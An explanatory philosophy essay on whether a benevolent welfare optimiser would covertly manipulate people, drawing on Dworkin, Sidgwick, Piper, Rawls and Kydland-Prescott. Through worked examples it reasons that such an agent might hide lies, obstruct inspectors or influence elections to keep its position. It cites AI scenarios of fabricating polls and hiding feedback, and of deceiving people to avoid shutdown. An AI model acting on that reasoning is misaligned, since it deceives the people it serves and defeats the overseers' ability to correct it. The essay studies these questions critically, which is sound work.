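# Optimising collective welfare and the risk of paternalistic manipulation

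## What do paternalism, manipulation and collective welfare mean?

Paternalistic manipulation means steering people for their own good by tricking them, pressuring them or influencing them without their notice. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to keep a patient hopeful practises it, and so might a government that arranges its citizens' choices without telling them why. Collective welfare is the well-being of all the members of a society combined into one measure. An optimiser is an agent, such as a person, a government or a machine, that chooses whatever action scores best on a stated objective. An optimiser whose only objective was to raise collective welfare over the long run might find that people choose better, by its own measure, when it misleads them or shapes their wishes without their knowing. Philosophers disagree about whether benevolence leads to covert manipulation, and about what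 exactly would be wrong with it.

### Paternalism

Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. Ben acts paternalistically towards Ann when (1) his act interferes with her liberty or autonomy, (2) he acts without her consent, and (3) he does so only because he believes the act will improve her welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

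Each condition has unclear cases. Threats of force, lies and withholding information that Ann has a right to all plainly interfere with her. But Dworkin leaves open whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a suicidal husband limits his liberty. Ben can act without Ann's consent even if she has not refused it, so influence that she never notices can still be paternalistic. The word "only" in the third condition causes the most difficulty, because legislators often have several reasons for one law. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strict. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a similar definition and expressly counts misinformation, and manipulation in general, as interference.

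The standard test case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill allows anyone to seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the harm is possible but not certain, Mill permits only a warning, unless the person is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A *soft* paternalist would hold him just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and would let him go on if he knew and wished to die. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

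A *weak* paternalist interferes with people's choices only when those choices defeat their own ends, while a *strong* paternalist may also override the ends themselves. If Ann prefers safety to convenience but never buckles up, a weak paternalist may force her to wear a seat belt because her habit defeats her own aim. If she rides a motorcycle and prefers the wind in her hair to safety, only a strong paternalist will make her wear a helmet, on the ground that her preference is itself a mistake. Dworkin describes this as the difference between errors of fact and errors of value.

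Paternalism is *pure* when it restricts only the people it protects, as when a town forbids swimming while the lifeguards are away. It is *impure* when it also restricts others, as when a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Policies for a whole society are very often impure, because a rule that protects careless people usually also restricts those who are already careful.

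### Manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. It lists ten other tactics he could try, such as charming her, exaggerating, making her feel guilty, nagging her, or leading her to doubt her own judgement. People ordinarily call all ten manipulation, and none of them is rational persuasion or coercion in the full sense of force or an irresistible threat. It is harder to say what they have in common, but most accounts fall into three rough families.

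One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the model case if it worked as well as legend has it, because the message would move the viewer without entering her deliberation. Taken literally, though, this definition is too narrow to cover any of Irving's tactics. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He manipulates them, but his plan depends on their ability to reason from what he says to a conclusion about him. Loosening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, since dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

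Gorin goes further with the example of Jacques, who believes that life would be meaningless without God and that a meaningless life would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques reasons his way to suicide. James's method does not damage Jacques's ability to reason. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons or sound arguments.

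On the trickery accounts, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason that looks like a good one. Shakespeare's Iago, who works Othello into unfounded suspicion, fits this description well, but political advertising fits it less well. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, cites the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Critics treat it as a model of manipulation, yet it is hard to find deception in its appeal to fear.

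Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure. For example, a patient might take a drug because her doctor has made it clear that he will be upset if she refuses. He has not convinced her, and she could refuse without great difficulty, but refusing would be awkward. These accounts cover nagging and emotional blackmail but not pure misdirection, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

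In 2025, Noggle proposed that all manipulation induces a mistake: trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure makes the target act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, denied that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. A workable definition combines the three families by treating manipulation as influence, other than coercion or rational persuasion, that works by tricking people, pressuring them or bypassing their reasoning. This doesn't explain what unites the three, but it identifies the tactics that matter for a benevolent optimiser.

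Noggle also distinguishes manipulating minds from manipulating situations. In a case he takes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man turned away by a psychiatric clinic climbs a water tower and threatens to make a scene. He fools the police, who bring him back and ask the clinic to admit him. The admitting officer is not fooled but now has little choice. Legislators who redraw electoral districts, or a chair who orders a series of votes to get a favoured outcome, do something similar. An agent with power over institutions can thus greatly influence what people do without changing their beliefs.

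### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that "manipulation is hidden influence". By hidden they mean that the target is not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. In a second paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators find and exploit weaknesses in a person's decision-making.

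The obvious objection is that manipulation often happens openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing and why. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is nearing thirty. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products and fully understands how they reached her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

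Klenk's further argument is less convincing. If manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman's flattery is not manipulation when the customer sees through it, and Klenk finds it odd that the customer's alertness should determine what the salesman did. But many words for influence apply only when the attempt succeeds. For example, nobody has persuaded Ann if she remains unconvinced. Susser and his colleagues can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed, though the cases of Janice and Zaire are harder for them to answer.

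Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than secrecy. On his account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. He may still care whether she has such reasons. Klenk applies this to parents and to well-meaning designers of choices, who may care a great deal whether the behaviour is good for the people they steer but pick their method because it works. A benevolent optimiser would often be in the same position, since explanations are useful to it only where they raise the score. Klenk suspects that such influence is often permissible, as with small children. He also accepts a drawback of his definition, which is so broad that coercion may count as a kind of manipulation.

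It is therefore clearer to treat covert influence as a separate idea. Influence is covert when the person is unaware of how it works or of its purpose, and could not easily find out. Not all manipulation is covert, and some covert influence is innocent, such as the help of a nurse whom the patient never notices during an operation.

Nudges show that people can be aware of one aspect of an influence but not another. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Students in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, but they may not realise that the manager put it there to make them eat more of it. In an office experiment that the entry on paternalism describes, workers paid for their coffee more often because of a painting of a pair of eyes above the coffee pot. Most of those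 questioned had not noticed the painting or had not connected it with payment. Whether such techniques are acceptable has long been disputed.

### Well-being and collective welfare

To act for Ann's good, or everyone's, an agent needs a view of what makes a life go well. There are three standard theories. *Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to *preference satisfaction* theories, Ann's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. According to *objective list* theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or autonomy, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

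Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment shows how much these accounts of welfare can differ. A person floats in a tank while the machine gives her the experience of a wonderful life. Judged by pleasure alone, her life is going very well. But if she wanted to have real friends and do real things, most of her preferences are unsatisfied, and she also scores poorly on an objective list that includes knowledge or real achievement.

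The same differences determine whether a lie harms Ann. For a hedonist optimiser, a deception that makes her happier and that she never discovers does her no harm. On a preference theory, it harms her in one respect if she wants not to be deceived, even if she never finds out. On an objective list that includes autonomy, it harms her in one respect whatever she wants. Dworkin notes that some people go further and deny that anyone can be better off after an infringement of her autonomy. If they were right, paternalism that infringes autonomy could never make people better off, but theirs is a claim about value, which no measurement of health or income could establish.

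Preference theories also need to distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want in speech, in a vote or in an instruction, from *idealised preferences*, which are what they would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. Ben-Moshe describes Mr R., a 42-year-old rider who is paralysed from the neck down after a fall and, a few days later, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request can therefore appeal to Mr R.'s own long-held values. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes, because society thinks the patient's religion mistaken, appeals to society's values instead. Ben-Moshe thinks the intern's interference is easier to justify, especially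 if Mr R. could come to agree with it through deliberation. But if Mr R. has had time to talk things through and still wants to die, his physicians should concede that he may mean it.

A *social welfare function* turns individual well-being into a figure for the whole society. The simplest is a sum. If *u*₁ stands for the well-being of the first person, *u*₂ for that of the second, and so on up to the *n*th, then

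*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*

and an optimiser picks the action that makes *W* as large as possible. This presupposes that one person's well-being is comparable with another's on a common scale. Other functions give extra weight to the worst off, and whether a sum is the right form is a question on which economists have proved theorems and philosophers still argue.

### Ann's good and everyone's good

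Because *W* is a sum, it can rise when one person is harmed, as long as others gain more in total. Suppose a lie lowers Ann's well-being by 2 units and raises that of each of a thousand other people by 0.01. The others gain 10 in total, so *W* rises by 8, and an agent that maximises *W* tells the lie. The agent deceives Ann for the good of society rather than for her own good, so the lie fails Dworkin's third condition and is not paternalism.

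Two of Gorin's medical cases show the difference, because both doctors use the same technique. Patients respond differently to the same odds depending on whether a doctor gives them as a survival rate or a death rate. In one case, a doctor uses this effect to help a severely depressed patient reach a decision that fits her own considered judgement but that her depression makes hard. In the other, Ms Jackson, who is ninety, demands an expensive treatment that Dr Rasmussin thinks would be wasted on her and that a younger or healthier patient could use. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, leaving out that 90 per cent do, and she declines. The first doctor can at least say that he ​acted for his patient's sake. Dr Rasmussin cannot defend denying Ms Jackson the treatment in this way, although he also wanted to spare her feelings. He has to argue that other people's gains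 justified misleading her, which is a claim about fairness between persons.

| | For the person's own good | For the collective good |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | A law makes Ann wear a seat belt because she will be safer | Officials make clean energy the default tariff and announce the reason |
| **Covert** | A doctor words the odds to help a depressed patient choose as she would when well | Dr Rasmussin words the odds so that Ms Jackson gives up a scarce treatment |

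A policy can mislead people both for their own good and for the good of others. Before a sharp bend, road engineers sometimes paint the lane lines closer together than usual, so that drivers feel they are going faster than they are and slow down. This protects both the driver and oncoming traffic. An engineer who did this only for the sake of those drivers would be a paternalist on Dworkin's definition. Another might do it only to maximise *W*, in which the driver's safety is one term among many. Read literally, Dworkin's "only because" condition means that this second engineer is not acting paternalistically, although the driver cannot tell the difference. Relaxing the condition to "partly because" would make the second engineer a paternalist too. That seems the better reading for policies that cover a whole society, where the people an optimiser misleads are usually among those it aims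 to help.

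## Why would an agent that wants only everyone's good manipulate in secret?

An agent with no selfish aims or ill will can still have an instrumental reason to manipulate people in secret, because covert influence is sometimes the most effective way to get them to make the choices that would be best for them all. The argument has four premises.

1. The agent ranks its possible acts by their outcomes alone, and the outcome it cares about is collective welfare, *W*.
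2. *W* depends partly on what people choose, such as how they vote or where they live.
3. The agent can influence those choices covertly as well as openly.
4. People resist influence that they can see, so covert methods sometimes work where open ones fail.

If all four hold, then by its own measure the agent should influence people covertly whenever the benefits of better choices outweigh the downsides of secrecy.

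Most people think lying is wrong in itself, which gives them a reason not to lie even before they consider the consequences. An agent that looks only at outcomes lacks that reason, so it weighs a lie's harms against its benefits as it would for any other action.

People resist some methods of influence when they can see them, but not all. An exaggeration cannot mislead anyone who recognises it as one, so it has to be covert to work. Guilt can work even when it is visible. Janice cancelled her trip to New York although her father was openly trying to make her feel guilty.

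### A coastal town

An invented example shows how the gains and harms of secret manipulation compare. A planning office calculates that moving a coastal town inland would save 40 expected lives, but the residents must approve the move in a vote. The office has a 0.5 chance of winning if it campaigns honestly and a 0.8 chance if it secretly exaggerates the danger. There is a 0.2 chance that someone later exposes the exaggeration, and the resulting loss of trust would do as much harm as losing *L* lives, perhaps because residents would then ignore genuine flood warnings.

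The honest campaign saves 0.5 × 40 = 20 expected lives. The exaggerated one saves 0.8 × 40 = 32, minus 0.2*L* for the risk of exposure. The office therefore does better to exaggerate when

(0.8 − 0.5) × 40 > 0.2*L*

which is true whenever *L* is below 60. If the office puts the damage to trust at 50 lives, it lies. If it puts the damage at 70, it tells the truth, though it is no more and no less benevolent than before.

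If the office gets better at hiding what it does and the chance of exposure falls to 0.02, the threshold for *L* rises from 60 to 600. Each halving of the chance of exposure doubles the damage the office is willing to risk, so getting better at concealment weakens its main reason to be honest.

The calculation above assumes that any exposure comes after the vote. If exposure came before the vote and sank the campaign, the exaggerated version would win only if nobody exposed it, so its probability of winning would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It would then save 25.6 expected lives, and the threshold for *L* would drop to 28.

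An agent with this objective and these beliefs would do better, by its own measure, to lie, but with different numbers it would do better not to. The result does not show how often real planners or governments have such beliefs.

### Sidgwick on esoteric morality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick worked through the same reasoning for an individual utilitarian in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). In Book IV, chapter 5, he gives two utilitarian reasons against lying. A lie harms the people it misleads, and it tends to weaken people's confidence in each other's word. In the coastal town, the office believes that the residents gain from being misled, so the first reason doesn't apply. *L* measures the loss of confidence, which occurs only if someone finds out.

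Sidgwick distinguishes between exceptions to moral rules that everyone could know about and exceptions that depend on secrecy. A man who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot may do no harm on balance. If such lies lead people to distrust anything anyone says about their vote, that distrust serves the purpose of the secret ballot. Everyone could accept this exception openly, which would make the rule against lying slightly more complicated.

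Other acts do good only when few people do them. Sidgwick points out that universal celibacy would be a disaster, yet society can openly permit celibacy because most people will still want to marry. It cannot openly permit lying, because if everyone accepted that lying was legitimate, their aversion to it would weaken. A liar who relies on other people's honesty therefore has to hide the exception he makes for himself.

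Sidgwick draws several conclusions from this, which he calls paradoxical and which make up what he means by an esoteric morality. A utilitarian may be right to do and privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate openly. He may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another, and to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do openly. If he can count on perfect secrecy, he may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend by private advice or example.

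Sidgwick concedes that ordinary people reject the idea that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right, and he thinks there are good utilitarian reasons for them to go on rejecting it. Social disapproval works only on acts that people know about, so a society should not encourage wrongdoers to hide what they do. Concealment also tends to damage the agent's own habits of truthfulness. Sidgwick therefore concludes that a utilitarian who accepts the idea should keep that belief fairly secret too.

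If the residents of the coastal town knew that the planning office approved of useful lies, they would discount everything it told them, including its honest warnings. The office is more effective if they believe it would never lie, so it has a reason to tell them that it wouldn't. But an office that really never lied would say the same thing, so the assurance gives the residents very little evidence about whether the office lies.

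Sidgwick thought such cases were uncommon. He wrote that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a generally useful rule would do no harm on the whole, and he expected these paradoxes to vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians. He himself seems to have tended to keep quiet rather than lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, he stopped criticising the church openly after 1870, apparently because he concluded that further attacks would not serve the general happiness. The same entry records that Bernard Williams attacked his doctrine as "Government House" utilitarianism and that Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have defended it.

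### Piper's argument that the secrecy never ends

Adrian Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, argues that an act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its own consequences, must keep more secret than Sidgwick thought. If his neighbours know how he decides, they can work out when he would secretly break a rule they rely on, and then his breach is no longer secret. To be able to break such rules in secret, he must hide his moral convictions as well as his particular acts.

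Piper argues that the problem would remain even if everyone were a utilitarian. If people did not know this about each other, each would have the same reasons for secrecy as before. If they did know, she thinks they would have trouble making promises at all. She follows D. H. Hodgson, who argued in 1967 that expectations among people who knew each other to be act-utilitarians would be circular. Keeping a promise does more good than breaking it only if the other person expects you to keep it, but that person has reason to expect this only if keeping it does more good.

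David Lewis and Allan Gibbard replied that shared precedents can break the circle. Two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis can each expect the other at the courts if people in their society have kept such agreements before. Piper answers that this assumes the practice whose origin needs explaining. She may be right about how promising could begin, but that matters little in a real town, where people already expect one another to keep promises and tell the truth.

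Piper's argument about friendship applies more directly to actual societies. Suppose a utilitarian tells a close friend how he makes decisions. The friend will infer that he made even this confession because it serves the general good. When the utilitarian advises him to do one thing, the friend cannot be sure that the advice isn't a way of getting him to do another. Piper concludes that people who know someone to be a consistent act-utilitarian are bound to feel suspicious, resentful and somewhat manipulated. This supports the premise that people resist influence they can see, though she argues from imagined cases rather than experiments.

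She also explains why the manipulation would be so widespread. Most goals are irrelevant to most of life. Someone who wants to learn to ride a horse, for example, has no reason to consider her taste in foreign films. But almost anything one person does with another might affect the general welfare, so a consistent utilitarian has to calculate in every friendship and every conversation.

A person can calculate how to influence someone without manipulating them. Piper takes this distinction from Lawrence Stern, who points out that a therapist can plan her responses for a patient's benefit while appealing fully to his reason. Piper thinks a utilitarian has to go further and bypass other people's reasoning whenever they do not openly share his goal. This inference is too quick, because the residents of the coastal town need not be utilitarians to want fewer deaths, and the planning office can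 give them true reasons that they already care about. Piper's argument does show that the office is always ready to manipulate, since it gives true reasons only as long as they work and switches to something else when they don't. Klenk defines manipulation as carelessness about whether a method reveals reasons, and by that definition this readiness may already count as manipulation.

Piper ends by comparing the utilitarian to parents, who also hide some of their intentions and arrange what their children see and hear. Parents can justify this by pointing to the adults their children will become, and they can stop when the children grow up. The utilitarian has no such justification or stopping point, and must go on regarding himself, in Piper's words, as "the only adult in a community of children".

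### When people can work out what the agent will do

Piper's utilitarian has to hide because others can work out from his aims what he will do. Governments can face a similar difficulty. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government that wants only to maximise its citizens' well-being will often have a reason to depart from its announced plans. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) explains that this can happen without any conflict between the government's aims and its citizens'. It happens because people act on their expectations of a policy before the government carries it out.

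One of their examples is an uninhabited area exposed to tropical storms. Suppose, using invented figures, that settling there would be worth 6 to the settlers, that unprotected settlers would lose 15 in storms, and that protecting them would cost the public 10. Nobody should settle, because the gain of 6 is less than the cost of protection. But once people have moved in, a benevolent government will spend 10 to prevent a loss of 15. People foresee this and settle, which leaves society worse off by 4.

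Before anyone moves, the government would like people to believe that it will never protect them. The belief would be false, but people would be better off as a group if they held it. Stanley Fischer (1979) named this kind of government in his title, *Dynamic inconsistency, co-operation and the benevolent dissembling government*. Leigh Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, notes that the inconsistency can appear even when preferences never change and everyone has perfect foresight. But she reports that it disappears in Fischer's model if the government pays for public goods only with taxes that do not distort people's choices.

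In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, however, the false announcement fails. The public understands the government's incentives and ignores what it says, so welfare is lower than if the government could bind itself in advance. Covert influence works only while people misjudge the agent or know less than it does. A benevolent agent facing a well-informed public can therefore do better either by binding itself or by hiding its objective and methods so that the public can no longer predict it. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to change, but an agent that looks only at outcomes would choose whichever option produced more welfare.

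### Why it would protect its own position

A benevolent agent can also have a reason to mislead people about itself, because they will follow its advice later only if they trust it now. *Political Correctness* (Stephen Morris, 2001) analyses an informed adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. If the decision maker suspects her of a bias towards one option, she may lie to avoid looking biased. When she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. In the repeated version of the model, she values her reputation only because it lets her later advice influence decisions.

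Suppose residents suspect a flood adviser of favouring relocation whatever the evidence. She learns that moving one street would save 2 lives, but recommending the move would make the town 10 percentage points less likely to follow her advice on a later decision, where following it would save 40 lives. Telling the truth would therefore save 2 lives now and lose 4 later on average, so she tells residents that the street is safe.

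The same reasoning applies to staying in office. Suppose the town would dismiss the planning office after a scandal, and the office expects to save 5 more lives a year than any successor would over the next 20 years. Exposure would then lose 100 lives, in addition to those lost through damage to trust. If the damage to trust accounts for 50 lives, *L* becomes 150. The table gives the expected lives saved minus the expected lives lost through exposure.

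| Cost of exposure (*L*) | Honest campaign | Lie, 0.2 chance of exposure | Lie, 0.02 chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| 150 | 20 | 2 | 29 |
| 700 | 20 | −108 | 18 |

So the threat of dismissal can lead the office to hide a lie more carefully instead of telling the truth. When *L* is 150, the office prefers the truth to a careless lie but prefers a careful lie to the truth, and it would give up other benefits worth as much as 9 lives to make its concealment that reliable. It would also have a reason to obstruct inspectors, or to influence an election that might replace it. The office can have these motives without any love of power, but only if it believes that its successor would do worse. If a replacement would do just as well, the extra 100 disappears.

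Isaac Asimov's fictional Machines, which run the world economy, reason about their own survival in much this way. A scenario in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes close to the coastal town. An AI system helping to plan a new city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It fabricates polls that show support for the plan and hides records of negative feedback, believing that people would agree if they knew better. But this system's long-term goal is to build its own plan, which is not quite the same as wanting people to flourish. A true welfare optimiser would drop the layout if it learned that people would be miserable there, although hiding complaints would make that harder to learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related argument that AI systems that maximise a reward rather than human welfare could gain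 from deceiving people to avoid being switched off.

### Which premises can a critic deny?

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one premise. Besides the four listed at the start, the calculation relies on two unstated premises, one about the downsides of secrecy and one about the accuracy of the agent's judgement.

- *Only outcomes matter.* A critic might impose a side constraint against deception, which would rule out the exaggerated campaign whatever the numbers. A milder change is to count being deceived as a harm in itself. If it were as bad for each of 6,000 voters as losing one five-hundredth of a life, the total harm would be 12 lives and would cancel the whole gain from lying. But a larger gain could still outweigh a harm of this kind.
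- *The outcome depends on what people choose.* Perhaps the office could build a sea wall without a vote. It would then have nobody to persuade, though residents might object to that as well.
- *The agent can influence people covertly.* If inspectors were certain to discover the exaggeration after the vote, the office would lie only when *L* was below 12.
- *People resist influence that they can see.* If an honest campaign would also win with probability 0.8, lying would gain nothing. Whether openness really weakens influence is a question for experiments, and the answer may differ from one method to another.
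- *Secrecy is costly only when it fails.* Sidgwick's worry about habits of truthfulness and Piper's about isolation from other people both concern costs that the agent pays even if nobody ever finds out. Call this certain cost *h*. The office then lies only if 12 is greater than *h* + 0.2*L*, and if *h* is above 12, no amount of skill at concealment makes the lie worthwhile.
- *The agent knows better than the people it misleads.* Suppose that the figure of 40 lives is an average. There is a 0.9 chance that the move would save 50 lives and a 0.1 chance that it would cost 50, because the new site has a hazard that the office has missed but that open debate would reveal. An honest campaign then wins half the time if the plan is sound and never if it is not, which saves 0.9 × 0.5 × 50 = 22.5 expected lives instead of 20. The exaggerated campaign still saves 32 before any cost of exposure, since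 it wins just as often when the plan is a mistake. The threshold for *L* falls from 60 to 47.5, and it falls further the more likely the office is to have made a mistake that the residents could have caught.

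## Can a policy be right if it works only while hidden?

The publicity condition requires that people could openly know a moral or political principle without defeating its purpose. Anyone who accepts it will reject a policy like the planning office's secret exaggeration, which would fail if the residents knew about it. Critics reply that secrecy is just one more fact to weigh along with a policy's harms and benefits.

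### Kant's test and Rawls's condition

Immanuel Kant gave the condition its classic form in an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). To test a maxim, or principle of action, that affects other people's rights, Kant asks whether the agent could announce it without defeating his own purpose. If the agent has to hide the maxim because everyone would otherwise resist him, Kant concludes that it is unjust, since he thinks only injustice could explain such general resistance.

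Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, points out that Kant uses the test to conclude that rebellion is always wrong, because rebels cannot announce their plans in advance, whereas a ruler can openly announce that he will punish them. But people who plot against a tyrant or hide refugees from a murderous government need secrecy because their enemies are powerful, even if their cause is just. Kant himself also saw that passing the test doesn't show that a policy is just, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust maxim and carry it out anyway.

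The test works better against a benevolent optimiser than against rebels, because the optimiser hides its methods from the people it wants to help. It can't blame their resistance on malice, so it has to claim that they would resist by mistake, which they can't dispute unless they know about the policy.

Some secrecy is compatible with Kant's test. A tax office can announce that it audits one return in fifty at random without revealing which ones, so taxpayers know the policy and can object to it. The planning office couldn't publish even its general rule, which is to exaggerate danger whenever that wins votes. Sidgwick similarly distinguished exceptions that everyone could know about from exceptions that depend on secrecy.

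John Rawls applied publicity to principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his thought experiment, people choose principles for their society assuming that everyone will know what the principles are. They therefore have to ask what would happen if everyone knew that everyone accepted a principle, as well as if everyone followed it. Rawls says only that "it seems reasonable to impose" this condition, and that its justification depends on the theory it belongs to. He does not claim that it follows from the meaning of morality. Samuel Scheffler replied that a consequentialist can simply deny that the condition seems reasonable to him.

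Kurt Baier made the bolder claim that "esoteric morality" is a contradiction in terms. Even if he were right about the word, the dispute would remain, because the planning office could grant that its secret principle isn't "moral" and still ask whether it should act on it.

### Government House

Bernard Williams used the term "Government House", the usual name for a colonial governor's residence in the British Empire, to describe the kind of society that Sidgwick's doctrine would permit. In such a society, a small elite knows that utilitarianism is the true theory, while everyone else follows simpler rules without knowing what justifies them. Members of the elite can discuss their policies with one another but not with the people who live under them.

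Williams also argued that utilitarianism undermines itself. He concluded that it is better for people not to believe it, because they will probably do more good that way if it is true, and disbelief is certainly better if it is false. Eggleston answers that Williams uses "better" in two senses. If the theory is true, disbelief is better because it has good effects, but if the theory is false, disbelief is better because it is correct. Derek Parfit likewise distinguished the theory people ought morally to try to believe from the theory with the best justification.

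Williams also objected that if utilitarians required only that people think in whatever way had the best results, utilitarianism itself would have disappeared. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), reply that some people will always believe the theory. They also doubt that the world would be better if nobody did, given the reforms that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick achieved. But this reply leads back to Government House utilitarianism, because if it is best for some people to know the true theory and for others not to, an elite will keep the rest of the population in ignorance.

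### Four cases for secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that Sidgwick was right about secrecy, and they illustrate his doctrine with four cases.

In the mildest case, two consequentialists believe that well-off people should give the poor everything they can do without. If they said so publicly, few people would comply and some might give up on ethics. Asking everyone for 10 per cent of their income would raise more money. The two therefore promote the 10 per cent rule, give more than that themselves, and reveal their real view only to a friend they know could meet the higher standard.

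In the second case, an officer trains a chosen few to break terrorists psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave open whether anyone could find people reliable enough for such training. In the third, a soldier with two small children has deserted, and the penalty is life imprisonment without exception. Only one or two trusted people know what he did. The general gives him duties behind the lines, has the records destroyed and orders him to tell nobody. The children keep their father, and the army stays strong because other fathers don't learn that they could desert and go free.

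The hardest case is a surgeon who could kill one patient on the operating table and use his organs to save four others without ever being suspected. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the killing would be right if the surgeon knew all this for certain, but they think it would be wrong to recommend it even in private. Real surgeons never have such certainty, and patients would stay away from hospitals if they feared their doctors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that it is probably best to tell doctors never even to consider killing a patient who wants to live.

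Many readers will take their revulsion at the surgeon as evidence against the theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the revulsion is good because it protects a useful rule, but that it does not show the act is wrong. This is consistent, but it makes their view very hard to test against people's moral reactions, since they would want people to feel the same revulsion whether or not the killing was right.

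### Does any moral theory pass?

Eggleston defends secrecy in a different way, by arguing that the publicity condition would rule out almost every moral theory. He distinguishes three versions of it:

- *The ban on self-effacing theories* rejects a theory if circumstances could arise in which it would require everyone it applies to not to subscribe to it.
- *The ban on esoteric theories* rejects a theory if circumstances could arise in which it would require even one such person not to subscribe to it.
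- *Rawls's publicity condition* adds that people must be able to acknowledge the theory to one another publicly.

The ban on self-effacing theories is the least demanding version, and Eggleston thinks that even this fails. People cannot simply choose what to believe, so a theory can require them not to believe it only by requiring or forbidding acts that affect their beliefs, such as setting up schools that teach something else. The ban therefore restricts which acts a theory may require. He argues that imposing it on consequentialists in advance assumes that they are wrong about those acts.

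Eggleston also argues that most moral theories, including common-sense morality, require people to prevent a disaster if they can do so without great personal sacrifice. If the only way to prevent one would also make everyone stop believing the theory, the theory requires its own disappearance and fails the test. Kant's ethics fails too if someone's only alternative to lying is an act that would make all rational beings abandon Kant's ethics. According to Eggleston, the only theories that pass are those that forbid any act that would end belief in them, however many lives or rights are at stake, and he finds such theories unreasonable.

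Eggleston admits that these situations are unlikely to arise. His argument shows that no sensible theory can guarantee publicity in every imaginable case, but it doesn't show that secrecy is acceptable in realistic ones. He also allows that a publicity condition limited to the actual world might still be useful for comparing theories. A utilitarian government would have a reason to deceive people whenever an ordinary vote looked close, while a Kantian one would have a reason to hide its principles only in a bizarre emergency.

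Eggleston also writes about moral theories, whereas Kant's test applies to particular maxims. The planning office could publish its entire moral theory and still lie about the height of the floods. Residents may have a decisive objection to that lie even if no theory has to be public in every possible circumstance.

### Hooker's reply

Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, judges acts in *Ideal Code, Real World* by the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results. He rejects the secrecy that Sidgwick allowed, even where it would do more good. He imagines a million people who can follow only very simple rules and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thinks the genius should follow the simple rules too, unless this would lead to disaster.

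De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this exception against him. They suppose that the million can defend their country only if they always hold their posts until someone orders a retreat. The genius correctly sees that one position is hopeless and runs. A television crew then asks him why he left. If he explains that he was avoiding a pointless disaster, others will start leaving their posts too, and the country will fall. So he has to lie. They conclude that Hooker also has to allow esoteric morality when it prevents a disaster. This seems right, but Hooker can still condemn secrecy that only produces a somewhat better outcome.

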